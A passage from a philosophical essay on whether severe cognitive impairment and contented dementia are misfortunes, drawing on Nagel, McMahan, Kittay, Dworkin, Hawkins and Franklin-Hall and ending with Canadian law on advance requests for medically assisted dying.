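The choice of baseline matters most for people who have never had the capacities that Nagel's man lost. McMahan limits his claims to human beings born with severe cognitive impairments who are almost entirely unresponsive to other people and their surroundings. He thinks their well-being is low because they cannot have deep personal relations, creative achievement or higher knowledge. But on the Native Potential Account they need not be unfortunate, since they may be doing well compared with what was ever possible for them. Their dependence on others makes them vulnerable to neglect, but good care can keep this from becoming a misfortune. He concludes that principles of justice that favour the badly off do not entitle them to special compensation, although beneficence still requires us to consider their interests. He acknowledges that this conclusion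 conflicts with common sense and will be painful to their families.

The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, rejects the comparison with animals on which this argument depends. McMahan quotes her asking whether we can say with certainty that any human being has the cognitive capacities of an animal. She writes of the comparison, "I do not know what that means", and observes that some people with severe impairments clearly appreciate music. McMahan replies that a human fetus that has just become conscious has less developed capacities than a chimpanzee, and that injury or a genetic defect could stop its development there. If no animal can appreciate music, he adds, people who do may fall outside the group he is discussing. This protects his argument but makes it apply to fewer people.

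Kittay also denies that only an individual's own mental capacities matter morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* quotes her definition of a social relationship as "a place in a matrix of relationships embedded in social practices". Someone can have such a place without continuing interaction between conscious individuals. A daughter with a severe impairment is still a daughter, and strangers owe her respect as one. The *Notes* include the objection that Kittay does not explain where the matrix ends. Under her definition, the injured man could also remain someone's son or husband whatever had happened to his mind. The definition does not settle whether he is badly off, because we owe respect to fortunate people too.

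Kittay argues in the interview *Disability, dependency, and care* that the experience of people like Sesha should make us reconsider what we mean by a "normal" or "good life". McMahan can agree that a person with a severe impairment may not be unfortunate, but only because he judges her by a lower standard than he applies to other people. Kittay questions the standard by which her life looks poor.

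### Which unrealised possibilities count?

Every life falls short of some imaginable better one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person without Superman's powers can't leap over tall buildings, but it would be silly to call this a harm. McMahan similarly says that he isn't unfortunate in being unable to fly, because no one else can fly either. If enough people learned to walk on walls, those who couldn't might come to feel unfortunate.

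Nagel asks whether a limitation that is normal for a species can be a misfortune, and he calls this the most serious difficulty for the view that death is always an evil. Blindness is not a misfortune for a mole, and he thinks it would not be one for humans if they were naturally blind. Most people think it tragic that Keats died at 24 but not that Tolstoy died at 82 (the ages are Nagel's; Keats was 25). Keats lost more, but this does not show that Tolstoy lost little. Perhaps people complain only about evils added to what was going to happen anyway.

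In the revised text Nagel adds that people already appreciate the goods that death takes from them, whereas a mole cannot appreciate vision. The injured man can no longer appreciate what he has lost, so the remark distinguishes him from the mole only if having once appreciated it is enough. McMahan's injured infant never appreciated adult goods. To count her as unfortunate, we have to appeal to her potential, and then we need the limit on potential that McMahan could not find.

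Nagel sees human mortality in two ways. From the outside, people have a natural lifespan of at most about a hundred years. From the inside, a man's future seems open-ended, and death cancels goods that could have gone on indefinitely. In the revised text, Nagel leans towards the inside view. If people normally lived a thousand years, he writes, death at 80 would be a tragedy, and as things are it may just be "a more widespread tragedy". If everyone were going to die after six months of agony, the agony would be no less unpleasant for being inevitable, and he asks why a deprivation should be different. One possible answer is that a deprivation, unlike pain, is bad only by comparison with something better, so it matters whether the better thing was ever a real possibility.

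## Contented people with dementia and their earlier wishes

Nagel calls his example "the case of dementia", and some real patients, like the injured man, no longer mind what has happened to them. A few of them had earlier written advance directives, instructions for their treatment once they could no longer decide for themselves, asking doctors to let them die. Even if dementia is a misfortune for a contented patient, it does not follow that death would be better for her.

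We judge whether decline is a misfortune by comparing life with dementia to the healthy life the person would otherwise have had. Deciding whether to treat a patient's pneumonia requires a different comparison, between living on with dementia and dying. Nagel's case concerns only the first comparison. In the earlier invented figures, the injury deprives Nagel's man of 160 of his 400 units of pleasure. If he dies just after the injury, he loses the other 240 as well. On a simple deprivation account, his death is then a further harm, larger than the injury. Nagel does not draw this conclusion, but it fits his remark that experience itself has positive value, enough to make life worth living even when its bad elements outweigh the good ones.

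Anyone who thinks a contented patient would be better off dead therefore needs a reason beyond the fact that decline is bad. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin appealed to the shape of the patient's life as a whole.

### Margo and the last scene of a life

Dworkin's main example in *Life's Dominion* (1993) is Margo. In *Eudaimonia and well-being*, Byers (2020) describes her as a sociable middle-aged woman with advancing dementia who clearly enjoys her life and expresses no wish to die. Dworkin holds that if such a woman had earlier written a directive refusing life-saving treatment, doctors would serve her best interests by following it.

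Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, which are interests in having pleasant experiences, from critical interests, which rest on a person's judgement of what makes a life good. As Hawkins (2014) sets out the argument in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, Dworkin assumes that patients at Margo's stage have only experiential interests left, and that critical interests matter more to how well a life goes. He also rejects the experience requirement, so on his view a critical interest can be satisfied without the person noticing. Margo's interest in not ending her life with dementia would therefore outlast her memory of it. Dworkin compares the last stage of a life to the last scene of a play, which affects the character of the whole work.

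On the invented figures, the better ending would have to be worth more than the 240 units lost through death. Dworkin seems to think that critical interests always outweigh experiential ones. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) finds this implausible, because a tiny gain in someone's critical interests is not worth intense and prolonged pain. If pain can outweigh a critical interest, years of pleasure might too.

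Byers objects that Dworkin gives almost no value to the life Margo is living now. She grants that people often sensibly put long-term goals before present happiness, as a student does by working through a holiday. But the student expects to enjoy the results later, whereas Margo would be giving up everything she has left for a result she will never know about.

Norman Cantor, whom Byers also discusses, would go further than Dworkin. The middle stage of dementia can last a long time without the person getting an infection that doctors could leave untreated, so Cantor wants people to be able to direct carers to stop giving them food and fluids, with sedation to prevent distress. He cares deeply about how others will remember the personality he has cultivated.

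In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan reaches a verdict like Dworkin's, but he starts from his view that a person's reasons to care about her own future depend largely on psychological unity. On this view, a healthy woman has little reason to care about her years with dementia, but once she has dementia, she is just as weakly connected to the woman who made the plans. Hawkins points out that this part of McMahan's theory, taken alone, favours keeping the patient alive, because her present desire to live prevails over the interests of distant parts of her life. McMahan gets the opposite result by adding that death would complete her life better.

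Hawkins finds Dworkin's final argument ambiguous. On one reading, the earlier self has interests of her own, which outweigh those of the later self. Hawkins argues against this idea by imagining Fariya, who once longed to publish her poems but is now an ambitious critic and glad that she never did. Publishing the poems now would harm Fariya, and nobody would weigh her younger self's wishes against that harm. A defender of Dworkin can reply that Fariya changed her mind, while a patient with dementia merely forgot what she wanted. Hawkins accepts that someone who appeals to the shape of a whole life can make this reply, so she needs a different argument against Dworkin.

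### Dresser and Jaworska

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser has raised the possibility that the patient is no longer the person who wrote the directive. If so, following the directive would mean treating one person according to another's wishes. This objection depends on a disputed theory of identity. Franklin-Hall adds that some patients have forgotten a value they once held but keep so much of their memory and personality that it is hard to regard them as new people.

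Dresser's other objection applies even if the patient is the same person. Someone writing a directive cannot know how she will feel about life with dementia. *Operationalizing the Intolerable Suffering Criterion in Advance Requests* (Nix 2024) cites evidence that people predict such things badly. People without a colostomy (a surgical opening in the abdomen for waste) expect life with one to be worse than people who have one say it is. Even people who used to have one overestimate how bad it is. This weakens a directive written from fear of a miserable old age more than one written by someone who expects to be happy with dementia and still does not want her life to end that way.

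Agnieszka Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's framework but denies that patients like Margo have only experiential interests. In a 1999 article she argues that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can still value things. They can give some reason why a thing is good, allow that they might be wrong about it, and feel pride or shame. None of this requires a view of one's life as a whole. Jaworska thinks that while a patient can still value things, her present values should guide judgements about what is best for her. In later work she lowers the threshold to the ability to care about something in a deep and lasting way. A man with the mind of a three-month-old probably falls below even this threshold, so on Jaworska's view the values he held before the injury would guide judgements about what is best for him.

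Franklin-Hall finds the threshold arbitrary and illustrates this with Ms Bell, who always wanted to keep her heirlooms in the family but now happily gives them to neighbours. On Jaworska's later view, the old wish has no bearing on Ms Bell's interests at 85, because she still cares about pleasing people. But if by 88 she can no longer care about anything, her interest in keeping the heirlooms in the family would return. This is strange, especially since we could have foreseen it three years earlier.

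### Rupina and what she can respond to

Hawkins designs her own example so that the patient's earlier wishes do not come from ignorance of dementia. Rupina wrote a directive refusing treatment for any potentially fatal condition if she developed Alzheimer's. She was well informed and knew that some patients are content, but disliked the thought of her life ending in dementia. She is now in the middle stage of the disease, happy most of the time, and afraid of dying. Hawkins asks what would be best for Rupina if she caught pneumonia, which antibiotics usually cure.

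Hawkins bases her answer on what she calls the nonalienness principle, which holds that something is good in itself for a person at a given time only if she responds positively to it then, or would if she were aware of it. Applying the principle means imagining a change only in what Rupina knows, not in her abilities, so what a healthy Rupina would think is irrelevant. Hawkins also holds that whatever is good for someone is good for her at some time. Rupina will not respond positively to being left to die, so Hawkins concludes that it is not good for her, whatever its effect on the shape of her life. Rupina's past desires matter only as a guide to what she might enjoy now. For example, a former music teacher who has forgotten her profession may still love playing the piano when someone sits her in front of one.

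Hawkins's principle is compatible with Nagel's verdict, even though the injured man does not respond negatively to his condition. The principle concerns only what is good or bad in itself, and an injury can also be bad because it prevents goods to which the man would have responded positively. We can therefore accept the principle, call the injury a misfortune, and still give the man antibiotics.

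Hawkins's claim about time is harder to reconcile with Nagel, who thinks a misfortune may have no definite time. A follower of Dworkin could use this idea to say that a well-completed life is good for Rupina without being good for her on any particular day. Hawkins replies that death is a special case because the person is gone when it happens, whereas ordinary goods happen at definite times within a life. Even someone who wanted her life to be an unbroken series of growing successes would get what she wanted at a definite time, just before she died. By that point in her own life, Rupina no longer cares how her life ends.

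Franklin-Hall tests Hawkins's principle on Jay, who abandoned his family and has written to his daughter to apologise. She leaves a message forgiving him, but he is so ill when he hears it that it only annoys him, and he dies without recovering. On Hawkins's principle, her forgiveness did Jay no good. Franklin-Hall thinks it did, because the illness kept Jay from responding as himself. He thinks that little more is needed to justify counting values that dementia has taken away. But the two cases seem to differ more than he allows, because Jay still has his values while he is ill and would be moved by the message if he recovered, whereas Rupina has lost hers for good.

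Hawkins's conclusion is only about Rupina's well-being. She leaves open whether respect for autonomy requires doctors to follow the directive anyway.

### Values a person never gave up

Franklin-Hall defends a limited version of the idea that some interests endure through dementia. He argues that we normally ignore a person's past values because she has revised them. Someone who could still understand why she once held a value is responsible for dropping it, even if she merely drifted away from it. A patient who has lost that understanding has not revised the value. Franklin-Hall quotes Dennis McKerlie's remark that such a patient "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". Her earlier value therefore still counts towards what is good for her.

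A person's earlier values can count alongside her present concerns without replacing them. Mr Amato, one of Franklin-Hall's examples, wanders half-dressed around his care home without minding, although he used to think privacy essential to dignity. He may still have an interest in being properly dressed, as well as in the company of the friends he has made there. Some old values lapse, such as a love of city life that depended on how the city made someone feel. Others count for less because they rested on false predictions about dementia.

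When past and present values conflict, Franklin-Hall asks us to imagine the person as she was just before her impairment, sympathetically observing her present self and learning that she is about to take that self's place. We then ask what she would want. He admits that this seems to favour the earlier point of view, but argues that only the unimpaired person can consider both. Christine Bryden, who has lived with dementia for many years, writes, "I am who I am now", and finds meaning in the present instead of in past events. Franklin-Hall takes this possible objection seriously and answers that, on his view, a patient's present perspective always matters too.

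He deliberately focuses on clothes and heirlooms because matters of life and death force an all-or-nothing choice. His test does not clearly settle Rupina's case. If the healthy Rupina could see how much she would enjoy her life with dementia, she might tear up the directive. Or she might stand by it, since she had already allowed for the chance that she would be happy.

### How closely patients resemble the injured man

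The philosophers in this debate mostly argue from Margo or from cases of their own. Hawkins cites Nagel's essay only as a defence of posthumous harm, and Franklin-Hall only for the man whose friends betray him. Neither mentions the contented infant. But McMahan connects Nagel's case with contented dementia in his review of Kraut.

Nagel's man loses his adult mind all at once and is free from care, but dementia usually develops over years. In its early stages, people know what is happening to them and can dread it. In the middle stages, they still have far more than an infant's mind. Rupina, for example, still values things and fears death. Many patients are also not contented. Hawkins stresses that frequent fear and anxiety are common in Alzheimer's, and Nix reports that up to 80% of people with dementia develop symptoms such as hallucinations, aggression, apathy or agitation. A hedonist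 can call such a condition bad without any special argument.

Foster's *In Praise Of Dementia* collects studies suggesting that contentment is not rare among people with dementia. Cahill and colleagues (2004) asked 98 people with dementia living at home about their quality of life. More than 70% called it good, very good or excellent, and 15% called it bad. Aggarwal and colleagues (2003) heard more negative accounts from 27 patients and 28 relatives. All the patients described a loss of independence, 56% described frustration or anger, and 48% described sadness or depression. Many criticised their care homes for offering few activities and little choice. In a study of 101 patients, Banerjee and colleagues (2006) found no correlation between quality of life and the severity of dementia.

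These studies are small and about twenty years old. Interviews also leave out people who can no longer answer questions, the patients most like Nagel's man. Nix notes that relatives and clinicians rate patients' quality of life significantly lower than the patients do, so other people's ratings cannot simply replace patients' own answers.

In *How do Persons With Dementia Suffer?*, the physician Karlawish argues that a patient's own word is not always enough to show whether they are suffering. Many people with dementia are partly unaware of their impairments and will say they are doing fine when a carer can see that they are suffering. One of his patients, a woman of 85, moved to a new apartment where she kept getting lost, became severely anxious and told her son that she wanted to die. After about two weeks he took her back to her home of some 40 years, and she was happy again almost at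 once. When Karlawish saw her, she had largely forgotten the episode. Her report would have been a poor record of those two weeks, but this is no reason to doubt that she was enjoying her life at home.

### Advance requests for assisted dying in Canada

Canada has allowed medical assistance in dying since 2016. Under federal law, people must be able to make the decision when clinicians assess them, and their condition must cause lasting suffering that is "intolerable to them" and cannot be relieved in ways they accept. Since 2021, some people whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable have been able to waive the final consent that clinicians otherwise need just before giving the drugs. Outside Quebec, clinicians cannot act on a request for assisted death in an advance directive, as Dying With Dignity Canada's *Dementia and medical assistance in dying (MAID)* (2023) explains.

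Quebec has permitted advance requests for assisted dying since 30 October 2024, although the federal Criminal Code still prohibits them. AQDMD, a Quebec group that supports assisted dying, reports in *Annonce d’Ottawa sur l’aide médicale à mourir* (2026) that prosecutors issued directives to reassure clinicians, but that some clinicians remained reluctant for fear of prosecution.

In October 2026 the federal government introduced a bill to remove the conflict. It would permit advance requests in provinces and territories that pass their own legislation for them, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026). In mid-November the bill was still before the House of Commons. Magennis and Carlson (2026) report in *Bill C-41 and Advance Requests for MAiD* that Alberta has already ruled out advance requests and Saskatchewan is legislating to do the same.

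Nix argues that clinicians should act on an advance request for an assisted death only if the patient is suffering intolerably at the time. Nix compares living on with dying, and assigns death a well-being of zero. Intolerable suffering that nobody can relieve puts a patient below zero, so an assisted death benefits her and is consistent with a clinician's duty of care. A contented patient is above zero, like the injured man with his 240 units, and would not qualify.

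A request that meets this condition is difficult to write. Someone might ask to die once she cannot recognise her family. But by then the disease may have changed her so much that failing to recognise them does not distress her, and clinicians who followed the request would end a contented life. She could instead specify behaviour that suggests suffering, such as agitation so severe that carers have to restrain her. But Canadian courts treat suffering as something only the patient can judge, and she may no longer be able to judge it or tell anyone. Nix thinks that an objective test of suffering might be justified here, but that nobody yet has a reliable one.

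An objective test like Karlawish's would not make a contented patient eligible either, since Karlawish counts people as free of suffering when good care lets them act on their intentions and have meaningful experiences. Nagel's man has undergone a misfortune, but he is not suffering in the sense the law requires. Dworkin would see this as a fault in the law, because a test based on suffering protects experiential interests and ignores critical ones.

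*Breaking down Bill C-41* (Magennis and Carlson, 2026) describes a further safeguard in Quebec's law. Clinicians must respect any sign that the patient refuses or resists, even if she made an advance request, though they may judge that a reaction such as flinching at a needle is not a refusal. This would probably protect Rupina, who says she is afraid to die. It would do less for someone with an infant's mind, who could not understand what there was to refuse. His protection would therefore depend on the suffering requirement.

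That requirement applies to assisted death, not to refusing treatment. As Nix explains, autonomy gives patients a right to decline a treatment but not to demand one that falls outside accepted practice. Rupina's directive only declines antibiotics, so her happiness does not by itself make it invalid.
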